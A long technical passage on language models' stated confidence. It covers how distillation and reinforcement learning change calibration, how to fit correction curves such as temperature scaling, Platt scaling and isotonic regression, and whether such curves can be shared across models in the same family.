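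Tao and colleagues' setup is closer to the situation of an overseer who sees only a model's own answers. However, their result comes from one model family and provides little evidence about how a tuned model will rate an answer that someone else supplies, as happens when one model checks another's work. A claim that post-training ruins or improves calibration is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the prompt and the answers being scored.

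### Reasoning training and distillation

Later stages of training are easier to compare, because several groups have built on the same open models. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of model descended from Qwen2.5, each at two sizes. The first is the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The second is a distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples, most of them long chains of reasoning, from an intermediate version of its much larger model R1. The third is the distilled model after reinforcement learning, on programming problems for the 14-billion-parameter version and on math for the 32-billion-parameter version.

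| Qwen2.5 descendant | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | SimpleQA ECE | Questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 35.8% | 0.469 | 0.625 | 1,136 |
| 14B, distilled | 54.0% | 0.244 | 0.719 | 102 |
| 14B, distilled, then reinforcement learning | 56.1% | 0.225 | 0.705 | 103 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 39.4% | 0.411 | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| 32B, distilled | 62.6% | 0.217 | 0.702 | 76 |
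| 32B, distilled, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 0.174 | 0.624 | 63 |

GPQA Diamond tests expert-level science. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and the last column combines it with a second set of factual questions.

On the science questions, distillation roughly halved the ECE and reinforcement learning lowered it a little more, again mostly because the models were right more often. Their average stated confidence, estimated by adding accuracy and ECE, was roughly 78% to 84% in all six rows. Confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which higher accuracy doesn't guarantee. With distillation, AUROC rose from 0.603 to 0.798 at 32 billion parameters and from 0.637 to 0.737 at 14 billion.

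On SimpleQA's factual questions, accuracy stayed between 5% and 8%, since a long chain of reasoning can't supply a birth date that the model never learned. The distilled models nevertheless stopped saying "I don't know", and their ECE rose from about 0.62 to above 0.70. Reinforcement learning brought it back down at 32 billion parameters but barely changed it at 14 billion. A deployer therefore can't infer from the science results that reasoning training makes stated confidence more trustworthy for factual lookups.

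Ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning problems rewards a model only for correct answers. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Any change in that confidence is a side effect of training, which helps explain why it rises on some questions and falls on others.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode affects its calibration much as the training that created that mode does. Tao and colleagues found that models across the Qwen3 series were better calibrated with reasoning on. In the reasoning models they examined closely, the share of highly overconfident answers fell by more than 20%.

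A quantized copy is the relative most likely to share a model's pattern of confidence, because quantization stores the finished model at lower precision without training it further. Tao and colleagues compared two quantized versions of Qwen3 models with the originals and found effects typically within 5%. Stated percentages became slightly better calibrated in small models and slightly worse in larger ones.

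### Training aimed at confidence itself

Some developers train a model's stated confidence directly, as Lin and colleagues did in 2022 with GPT-3 on arithmetic. ConfTuner, a 2025 method, applies a version of the Brier score to the final confidence token, so the loss is lowest when the stated confidence matches the model's real chance of being right. It was designed for models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, and it doesn't train any percentages the model mentions before the final one.

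Reinforcement learning can include the same idea. One method, known as RLCR, gives each reply the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%, so the model has a reason to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

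The reward works less well in practice than in theory. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used it to train Qwen3-8B on math problems. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift among a few common confidence values so that its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but it had not learned to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On a harder set of math problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

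The cause lies in how reinforcement learning explores. A model learns only from replies it actually produces, and before this training fewer than 5% of the replies from Qwen3-8B and two other models carried a confidence below 50%. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence level $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for doing so, and $J$ its average reward over all levels. Wang and colleagues show that the push toward level $i$ is

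$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose a model is right half the time on some kind of question and can state either 95% or 50% confidence. The Brier part of the reward averages −0.4525 for 95% and −0.25 for 50%, so 50% is better. If the model already says 50% half the time, the push toward it in training is 0.051. If it says 50% only once in a hundred replies, the push is 0.002, about 25 times weaker, because the model has few 50% replies to learn from.

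Before reinforcement learning begins, they train the model to use a wider range of confidence levels. They sample 50 replies to each question and label each reply with the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that were right and the reply's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30% were right, a right reply is labeled 65% and a wrong one 15%. They then train on equal numbers of replies at each confidence level. Starting from this model improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, measured over 16 sets of questions.

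Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to Qwen3-14B's internal activity just before it gives its answer, and used it to estimate the chance that the answer was right. In one case, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The probe's estimate was 66%, so they changed the stated confidence to 66% and left the answer and the reasoning alone. They then trained the Qwen3-14B base model on many such replies. Its ECE on factual questions from unfamiliar datasets was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the ordinary reasoning model. The two models have the same size, base and original developer, but the ordinary reasoning model needs a far larger correction.

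### What a descendant inherits

The same experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that patterns of confidence pass from one model to another. As a control, Xi and colleagues trained the base model on the reasoning model's replies without rewriting the percentages. The trained model was nearly as miscalibrated as the reasoning model. Rewriting the percentages largely removed the miscalibration, so the trained model's pattern of confidence followed the numbers in its training text.

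A model can also inherit habits from the model it was trained from. Qwen3-8B favored the same numbers before and after reinforcement learning, even though the training penalized them. The six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested before and after tuning provide weaker evidence. The two Llama base models had the lowest ECEs for stated confidence and the two Gemma base models had the highest, and the tuned versions kept that order. But two models from each of three families are too few to tell whether the base models' habits persisted or each developer tuned both of its models in the same way.

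When a student copies a teacher's confidence without its knowledge, the student ends up worse calibrated than the teacher. If both state an average confidence of $q$ and both are overconfident, with accuracies $a_T$ for the teacher and $a_S$ for the student, then

$$q - a_S = (q - a_T) + (a_T - a_S).$$

If a student model has the same confidence as its teacher, its gap between confidence and accuracy equals the teacher's gap plus the difference in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and its 32B student fit this pattern, except that the student was even more confident than R1. R1 left 81 factual questions unanswered and the student left 76, so they were about equally willing to answer. But R1 was right on 29.7% of the SimpleQA questions and the student on 7.3%. Their ECEs were 0.324 and 0.702, which implies average confidences of roughly 62% and 77%.

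This doesn't prove copying, because the distilled models also missed the general alignment training that the ordinary Qwen chat models received. That training may be where a model learns to say "I don't know". Under either explanation, deployers have reason to be wary of a distilled model's confidence about obscure facts.

A teacher can also pass on certainty that depends on information the student will never have. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply and the teacher scores it token by token. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. With that help the teacher is close to certain, and the student learns to write "confidence: 1.0" for problems it must solve without it.

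In Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on science questions, one such method raised average stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. Another raised confidence to 93.5% and accuracy to about 81%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, the gap between them shrank from 59 points to 48 with the first method and 13 with the second. Confidence rose and the gap shrank in all eight combinations of model, method and task that they report. Their evidence that this training inflates confidence is good, but the claim that it makes overconfidence worse doesn't fit their table. Replacing the teacher's confidence number with the student's actual success rate narrowed the gap much further in most cases, to between 3 and 12 points for Qwen3-8B on science.

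Token probabilities show a similar transfer. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a small student model trained to match a larger teacher's probabilities on algebra problems. The teacher averaged 74.5% confidence and 44.7% accuracy, while the student averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns more generally that matching a teacher's probabilities can transfer its accuracy without transferring its calibration.

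This evidence only weakly supports predicting one released model's confidence from another's. Most of the experiments used a teacher and student from the same developer, many tested only one or two students, and the last two measured token probabilities. For agents, which take many steps on their own, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller students as largely untested. Deployers of commercial models face a more basic obstacle, because a provider that doesn't publish a model's size is unlikely to disclose which other models' outputs were used to train it.

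### Family name, training stage or exact model?

The exact model is the best predictor of calibration error. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.086, while Flash-Lite's was 0.344. An overseer could not have predicted Flash-Lite's higher error from any label the two models share.

Training stage is the next most useful label, provided the overseer knows what kind of question the model will face. On expert science questions, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 descendants that had been through the same stages differed by at most 0.06 in ECE. But at both sizes, the instruction-tuned model's ECE was 0.19 to 0.24 higher than those of its two reasoning-trained relatives. Adding reinforcement learning after distillation made a smaller difference, 0.02 at 14B and 0.04 at 32B. On obscure facts, ECE varied much less between stages, and the stages ranked in a different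 order.

A model's family name helps predict its calibration mainly when the models being compared are at the same training stage. Among the tuned chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence differed by no more than 0.10 between the two members of each family, while the Llama and Gemma averages differed by 0.23. But models descended from Qwen2.5 had ECEs from 0.174 to 0.469 on one set of science questions, and a person choosing among them may see little more than the family name.

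## How is a correction curve fitted?

To fit a correction curve, a deployer marks a sample of the model's answers as right or wrong, picks a type of curve, and runs a short program that finds the version closest to the marks. The program takes well under a second, so marking the answers is nearly all the work. Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers, is usually the best first choice for stated confidence. The better-known temperature scaling has only one, and it can't correct a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, as is the case for several of the small models in Shen's study.

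### From marked answers to a tested curve

The answers should come from the prompt and settings the service will use, since both affect stated confidence. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, count a reply without a readable answer and confidence as a wrong answer with maximum confidence. That penalty makes sense when comparing models, but in a calibration set it would lower the corrected value for every answer the model actually gave with a confidence of 100. A deployer should exclude unreadable replies from the calibration set and handle them separately.

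The curve estimates the chance that an answer meets the definition of "right" used in marking. For open questions, Nikas and colleagues require an exact match with a reference answer. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models score texts for qualities such as politeness, and counted a score as right if it fell within a set distance of the human score, such as 10 points out of 100. A stricter definition lowers the whole curve, and so do marking errors that count right answers as wrong. The automatic grader in Cacioli's study that missed 53% of one model's right answers would have made that model's curve far too low.

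Some of the marked answers must be held out of the fitting, because any curve looks more accurate than it is on the answers used to fit it. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured this effect on Laya, a small model that chooses among listed options and computes a probability for each. Laya doesn't state its confidence in words, but the fitting problem is the same. Two flexible methods, isotonic regression and histogram binning, had a calibration error of 0.000 on the answers used for fitting, but 0.108 and 0.059 on the held-out answers. Platt scaling's error rose from 0.035 to 0.078. Temperature scaling had almost the same error on both sets, 0.074 and 0.073, because it has only one adjustable number and can't fit much noise.

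The simplest way to test a curve is to set aside some of the marked answers, as Shen did. When marked answers are scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them. Khan and Misri divide the answers into five parts, fit a curve on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until every answer has a correction from a curve fitted without it. Nikas and colleagues use ten parts and repeat the procedure 20 times on TruthfulQA. After the test, the deployer can fit the final curve on all the marked answers.

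Even a perfect correction curve will leave an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero on a finite test set. Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated confidence and found that chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.05 in a group of 681 answers and 0.20 in a group of 25. A difference of 0.01 between two methods on a few hundred answers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

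Most of the methods below choose their numbers by minimizing the log loss:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[\,y_i \ln g(c_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\bigl(1-g(c_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated confidence of answer $i$, $g(c_i)$ is the corrected value, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, the log loss is lowest on average when the probabilities match the true chances of being right, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. The loss for a wrong answer is 0.69 at 50% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

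### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling works on the logit of the confidence, which is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The logit is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%. The method divides it by a number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability:

$$g(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

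A $T$ above 1 moves every confidence toward 50%, and a $T$ below 1 moves it away, except that a stated 50% never changes. This $T$ is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced many researchers to the method and described it as the simplest of those tested and "often the most effective".

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence and 50% of the time when it states 80%. The logit of 95% is 2.94 and the logit of 70% is 0.85, so a temperature of 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5, corrects the 95% answers. The same temperature turns 80% into about 60%, which is ten points too high. Only an infinite temperature would bring 80% down to 50%, and it would bring 95% down to 50% as well. With equal numbers of answers at the two levels, the log loss is lowest at a temperature of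 about 4.35, which turns 95% into 66%, four points too low, and 80% into 58%, eight points too high.

### Platt scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling adds a second number, so the curve can move up or down as well as stretch:

$$g(c) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

Two numbers are enough to match both levels in the example. The slope is the change in the corrected logit divided by the change in the stated one:

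$$a = \frac{0.847 - 0}{2.944 - 1.386} \approx 0.54, \qquad b = 0 - 0.54 \times 1.386 \approx -0.75.$$

The curve turns 95% into 70% and 80% into 50%. It also corrects confidence levels that the calibration set didn't contain. For example, a stated 90% has a logit of 2.20, which the curve maps to 0.44, or about 61%.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b = 0$ and $T = 1/a$, which is why Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) skipped it in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*. When $b$ minimizes the log loss, the average corrected confidence on the calibration set exactly equals the model's accuracy there, because otherwise raising or lowering $b$ slightly would improve the fit. Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee this match.

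John Platt designed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores have no upper or lower limit. Some software still applies the formula directly to a probability, as $\sigma(ac+b)$, without taking the logit first. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that this version can't leave a score unchanged, so it distorts confidence that was already accurate. The logit version leaves every score unchanged when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. In the example, the two versions give similar results for a stated 90 (61% and 64%) but not for a stated 99 (85% and 75%). A deployer should check which version a software library uses.

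Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, proposed as an improvement on Platt's method, has three numbers:

$$g(c) = \sigma\bigl(a \ln c - b \ln(1-c) + d\bigr).$$

Setting $a = b$ in beta calibration gives Platt scaling, and also setting $d = 0$ gives temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that the third number lets the curve bend. If both axes use logits, Platt scaling is a straight line, while beta calibration is roughly two straight lines that meet at 50%, with a slope close to $a$ below that point and close to $b$ above it.

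Language models rarely state less than 50% confidence, so the lower line is fitted to few answers and hardly affects the result. The figures from Wang, Deng and Yang are consistent with this explanation. For each of the eight models whose stated confidence they corrected, the Brier scores after Platt scaling and beta calibration differed by no more than 0.004. Beta calibration is more useful for models that use the whole scale, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

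### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Histogram binning sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and replaces each confidence with the success rate of its bin. The crude correction of the ten answers in the first section was histogram binning with one bin per confidence level. With this method, a higher stated confidence can get a lower corrected value.

Isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as confidence rises. It starts with the success rate at each confidence level and works upward. When a level has a lower success rate than the one below it, the algorithm merges the two, gives both their combined rate, and checks again. Suppose the model in the example gave 20 answers at 80, ten of them right, and ten answers at 70, six of them right. The 60% success rate at 70 is higher than the 50% at 80, so the algorithm merges the levels and gives both 16/30,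 or 53%.

Neither method assumes a particular shape, which helps when the true curve is irregular. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, recommends such methods for badly calibrated models whose errors don't fit a simple formula. However, small groups of answers can produce extreme results. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, with 25 answers, isotonic regression corrected every answer's confidence to exactly 0% or 100%. Ten right answers in a row are enough to create a step at 100%, which an overseer's software would treat as certainty. Khan and Misri suggest limiting the output to between 2% and 98%.

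### Answers of 100 and a few round numbers

One difficulty in applying these methods to stated confidence is that models often state 100%, which has an infinite logit. Similarly, the logit of 0% is negative infinity. The usual solution is to clip the value, for example by treating 100% as 99.99%. The choice of clip can change the result considerably. The Platt curve in the example turns a stated 100% into 85% if the clip is at 99%, 95% if at 99.9%, and 99% if at 99.99%.

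Khan and Misri had the same problem with Laya, whose recorded probabilities had only four decimal places, so many were exactly zero. For questions with twelve options, the best temperature was 4.20 when they replaced zeros with a clip of one in a billion, 2.84 with one in a million, and 2.25 with one in twenty thousand. The calibration error on held-out answers hardly changed, because each temperature was fitted to the clip it was used with. The correction can be inaccurate when someone fits a curve with one clip and applies it with another, so the clip should be stored with the curve.

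*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) asks for a confidence from 0 to 99, which caps the logit at 4.6, but a stated 0 still needs to be clipped. If enough answers are given at 100, another option is to leave them out of the fit and replace a stated 100 with their success rate.

The other difficulty is that models use only a few round numbers. The models in Shen's study each used an average of about 20 confidence levels, and some models give nearly all their answers at one or two. If a model always states a confidence of 95, no amount of data can determine a slope, because many lines pass through a single point.

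Fitting a curve isn't much easier for a model that almost always states 95. Suppose 190 of 200 marked answers have a stated confidence of 95, and 70% of those are right. The other ten have a stated confidence of 80. If five of those ten are right, the slope is 0.54. If seven are right, the slope is zero, and the curve corrects every answer to 70%. If eight are right, three more than in the first case, the slope is negative, and the curve gives a stated 80 a higher value than a stated 95.

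The fitted slope can also grow without limit. If every answer above some confidence level is right and every answer below it is wrong, the log loss keeps falling as the slope grows, so no slope is best. Khan and Misri's first program reached a slope of 79,820 on one group that was nearly separated in this way. They fixed this by limiting the size of each step in the search, and their program also includes a small penalty that draws the slope toward 1 and the intercept toward 0. A deployer should check the fitted slope before using any Platt curve. The slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and question set that Shen tested.

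### The limit of temperature scaling

Shen proves in two lines that no temperature can calibrate a model whose stated confidence is always above 50% and whose accuracy is below 50%.

1. If $c > \tfrac12$, then $\text{logit}(c) > 0$, so $\text{logit}(c)/T > 0$ and $g(c) > \tfrac12$ for every $T > 0$.
2. The average corrected confidence $\bar g$ is therefore above $\tfrac12$, and since ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, $\text{ECE} \ge \bar g - A > \tfrac12 - A$.

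A model that is right 25% of the time will therefore have an ECE above 0.25 at any temperature. Shen tested the prediction by searching for the best temperature between 0.1 and 100. In eight of the 22 combinations, the search reached 100, so an even higher temperature would probably have been better. The third column below gives the limit from the proof.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Limit on ECE | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
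|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, science | 33.7% | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.276 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Llama3.2-1B, science | 26.4% | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.070 |
| Llama3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.073 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| Gemma3-1B, science | 25.5% | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
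| Gemma3-1B, TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.088 |

Shen describes all eight as within one percentage point of the limit. By the published figures, five are that close and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it. The prediction holds up well either way, and the cap on the search probably explains much of the remaining gap. For example, a stated confidence of 100%, clipped to 99.99%, still comes out at 52.3% after its log-odds are divided by 100. Platt scaling did much better than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases. Temperature scaling did slightly better for Qwen2.5-1.5B because that model's accuracy was close to 50%.

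The limit applies because a stated confidence is a single number. When a classifier gives a probability for each of twelve options, a high temperature spreads the probability over all twelve and can lower the top one to about 8%. In Laya's twelve-option group, the typical top probability was 99.9%, and temperature scaling lowered it to between 41% and 93% for most answers. The method's good reputation comes largely from classifiers of this kind, so that reputation is a poor guide to how well the method will work on a percentage that a model writes out.

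### How the methods compare

Zhao and colleagues compared four methods on the stated confidence of two models with three billion parameters each. They fitted each curve on half of the answers and measured ECE on the other half. PopQA and NQOpen ask for short facts, while MMLU is multiple-choice.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Platt | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
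| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.302 | 0.147 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.304 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.232 | 0.078 |

On the factual questions, temperature scaling removed about half of the error, while Platt scaling removed nearly all of it. Shen's proof accounts for the difference. Qwen2.5-3B answered about a fifth of the NQOpen questions correctly, which puts the limit near 0.30, and temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.304. On MMLU, where the model was less overconfident, temperature scaling did as well as Platt scaling.

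The last two columns are harder to believe. PopQA and MMLU each have about 14,000 questions, so each half had about 7,000 answers, which is plenty for histogram binning. Yet histogram binning increased the error on MMLU from 0.176 to 0.232. Two random halves of that size shouldn't differ so much, so the cause may be how the researchers split the answers or set the bins. The table is good evidence about temperature and Platt scaling but weak evidence about the other two methods.

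Other studies find little difference between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Across Shen's 22 combinations, the average ECE was 0.343 before correction, 0.122 with temperature scaling, 0.055 with Platt scaling and 0.051 with isotonic regression. Shen chose each temperature to minimize ECE, but temperature scaling still did worse than the other two methods. Wang, Deng and Yang fitted their curves on 1,000 texts per dataset, and their average ECEs ranged from 0.017 to 0.038 with Platt scaling and from 0.022 to 0.039 with isotonic regression. With so few confidence levels in use, any curve that can move freely up and down will pass close to the same points.

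Shen still preferred Platt scaling, because isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 confidence levels into 5.3, and sometimes into one. That leaves an overseer fewer places to set a threshold. Shen also writes that both methods improved calibration every time, but Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions was the one exception. Its ECE was only 0.023 before correction, and all three methods raised it slightly. If a model's uncorrected error is no larger than chance would produce, it is better not to correct its confidence.

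Smooth curves also did better than methods based on bins in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which ran nearly 2,000 experiments with models that classify images or rows of data. It compared methods mainly by Brier score, because ECE depends on how the bins are set. But *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most for token probabilities on math questions. Token probabilities take many more values than stated percentages, so a flexible curve like isotonic regression has more distinct values to fit. Using ECE instead of Brier score could also have changed which method did best.

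### Collapse toward the average

Wang, Deng and Yang (May 2026) come to the opposite conclusion about Platt scaling. They warn that Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression tend to push all of a model's confidence scores into a narrow range around its average accuracy. ECE then falls almost to zero, but the overseer can no longer use the scores to judge which answers are more likely to be right. They recommend temperature scaling, which they say keeps the scores spread out.

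The warning about ECE is correct, as the earlier example shows. If the model gives equal numbers of answers at confidence 95 and 80, its overall accuracy is 60%.

| Correction | 95 becomes | 80 becomes | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 80 | 0.275 | 0.306 |
| Temperature of 3.5 | 70 | 60 | 0.049 | 0.235 |
| Platt scaling | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0.230 |
| Average accuracy for every answer | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.240 |
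| 50% for every answer | 50 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

Measured by ECE, Platt scaling is no better than giving every answer 60% confidence. Its Brier score is better, but only by 0.010, because the model's two confidence levels aren't very informative.

The table also shows a problem with the recommendation. Temperature scaling leaves the two levels 10 points apart, while Platt scaling leaves them 20 points apart. Temperature scaling can lower an overconfident model's scores only by moving them toward 50%, which brings them closer together, and this effect is stronger for more overconfident models. Platt scaling can lower the scores by shifting them, so it can keep more of the distance between them.

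Wang, Deng and Yang's results for stated confidence follow the same pattern. These are four of their eight models, with scores averaged over nine datasets.

| Model | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, Platt | Brier, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.485 | 0.157 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.251 | 0.024 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.420 | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.033 | 0.172 |
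| Ministral-8B | 0.504 | 0.133 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 0.339 |

They write that Platt scaling's Brier scores are disproportionately high, but for every model those scores are lower, and therefore better, than temperature scaling's. With temperature scaling, all eight models scored between 0.247 and 0.258, and a model that stated 50% for every answer would score 0.25. Temperature scaling had evidently flattened the confidence scores too, but around 50% rather than around the accuracy. The large ECEs that remained suggest that the models were right less than half the time on most of these tasks, which is where Shen's limit applies.

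When Platt scaling gives nearly every answer the same value, it is usually because the model's stated confidence contains almost no information about which answers are right. If right and wrong answers both have a stated confidence of 95%, the corrected value for all of them should be the model's accuracy. An overseer who accepts only answers above 90% may then accept none, which is better than accepting hundreds of answers that are right 20% of the time.

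Temperature scaling is a reasonable choice when the model is right well over half the time and is overconfident by a similar factor at every confidence level, as Llama-3.2-3B seems to have been on MMLU. It is also safer with very few marked answers, because it can't reverse the curve and a chance result at one rare level can't flatten it completely. Platt scaling is better for a model that is often wrong but nearly always states high confidence. A deployer unsure which case applies can fit both on the same answers and keep the one with the lower Brier score on held-out answers. If assigning the model's average accuracy to every answer scores just as well as either method, the deployer can use that single number and look for a better signal than stated confidence.

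## Should each model have its own curve?

Each model should have its own curve if the deployer can grade at least a few dozen of its answers, and preferably a couple of hundred. With fewer, the best estimate combines the model's own record with those of similar models. The evidence for sharing one simple curve across a family, or across all models, is weak, though one study found that a much more elaborate predictor works better when it learns from many models at once.

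### What a narrower group costs

A deployer can fit one curve for all its models, or a separate curve for each family, size band, training pipeline or exact model. Narrower groups contain models that are more alike, but they leave fewer marked answers for each curve.

Suppose a deployer runs twelve models, four from each of three families, and can afford to mark 1,200 answers, all with a stated confidence of 90%. The models are right about 70% of the time at that level, but each one typically differs from its family's average by 10 percentage points. If $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of marked answers behind a curve, the typical error of the corrected value is roughly

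$$\sqrt{\text{mismatch}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A family curve is based on 400 marked answers, so chance adds only 2.3 points of error, but the 10-point mismatch remains and brings the total to 10.3 points. A curve for one model is based on 100 answers and has no mismatch, so its error is 4.6 points. If the models differed from their family's average by only 2 points, the family curve would be better, with an error of 3.0 points. The choice therefore depends on how much the models in a group differ.

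### Shared and separate temperatures

Shen made the most direct comparison for stated confidence, covering the 14 combinations of model and question set in which the search for a best temperature didn't reach its upper limit. The first and last rows below are averages of the published figures for those combinations.

| Correction | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.224 |
| One temperature for everything | 0.157 |
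| One temperature per question set | 0.155 |
| One temperature per model and question set | 0.072 |
| One Platt curve per model and question set | 0.051 |

Choosing the temperature by question set alone made almost no difference to the error, but choosing it by both question set and model halved it. The best temperatures for different models were far apart even on the same questions. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.97, which leaves a stated 90% almost unchanged, and Gemma3-4B needed 3.24, which lowers it to 66%, so any temperature the two models share will be wrong for at least one of them.

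Shen concludes that deployers must fit a separate curve for each model and task. The comparison supports doing this rather than using one curve for everything, but Shen didn't test a curve for each family or size band. Shen also shared only temperatures across models and tasks, and temperature scaling was the weakest of the three methods tried.

Separate curves also worked well in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of four models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032.

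### Would a family or a size band be enough?

Shen's published accuracies allow a rough test of the groupings that the study left out. Most of the eleven models' stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so a curve borrowed from other models mostly just gives their accuracy. The table shows the average gap between a model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of the other models in its group. The size bands are 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, 3 to 4 billion, and 7 to 14 billion.

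| Source of the borrowed accuracy | Science questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| All ten other models | 21.7 points | 17.5 points |
| Other models in the family | 27.4 points | 20.1 points |
| Other models in the size band | 11.3 points | 10.5 points |
| The model's own 200 marked answers (expected error) | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

Of the three borrowed sources, the model's family was the worst, behind even all the other models together. Each family here runs from very small models to much larger ones, so a model's siblings are mostly the wrong size. Borrowing only from siblings of similar size should work better. The size band was the best of the three, as we would expect if size is a stand-in for accuracy, but its error was still four to five times that of 200 marked answers.

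*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares the calibration of models from one family. When asked for a confidence percentage, the smaller models were severely overconfident and the 70-billion-parameter model was not. The smaller models differed much less from one another, so they might have been able to share a curve, but one curve for the whole family would have failed.

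*Thermometer*, by Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), comes closest to testing a family curve. (This is Maohao Shen, not the Jianru Shen of the eleven-model study.) They trained a small auxiliary network to predict the right temperature for a set of questions from the language model's internal activity, without marked answers to those questions. Temperatures predicted with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

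That result is encouraging for family curves, but it doesn't show that a sibling's temperature works as well as the model's own, because the researchers compared it only with no correction. They also corrected token probabilities, not stated confidence. An overconfident model's token probabilities may need much the same adjustment as its siblings', but the right correction for a stated 90% depends heavily on each model's accuracy.

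### Borrowing from a parent or a training run

Some evidence supports grouping models by training pipeline. Among the Qwen2.5 descendants that Zeng and colleagues tested, models that had been through the same training stages had similar calibration errors on science questions. But a deployer usually knows little about a commercial model's pipeline.

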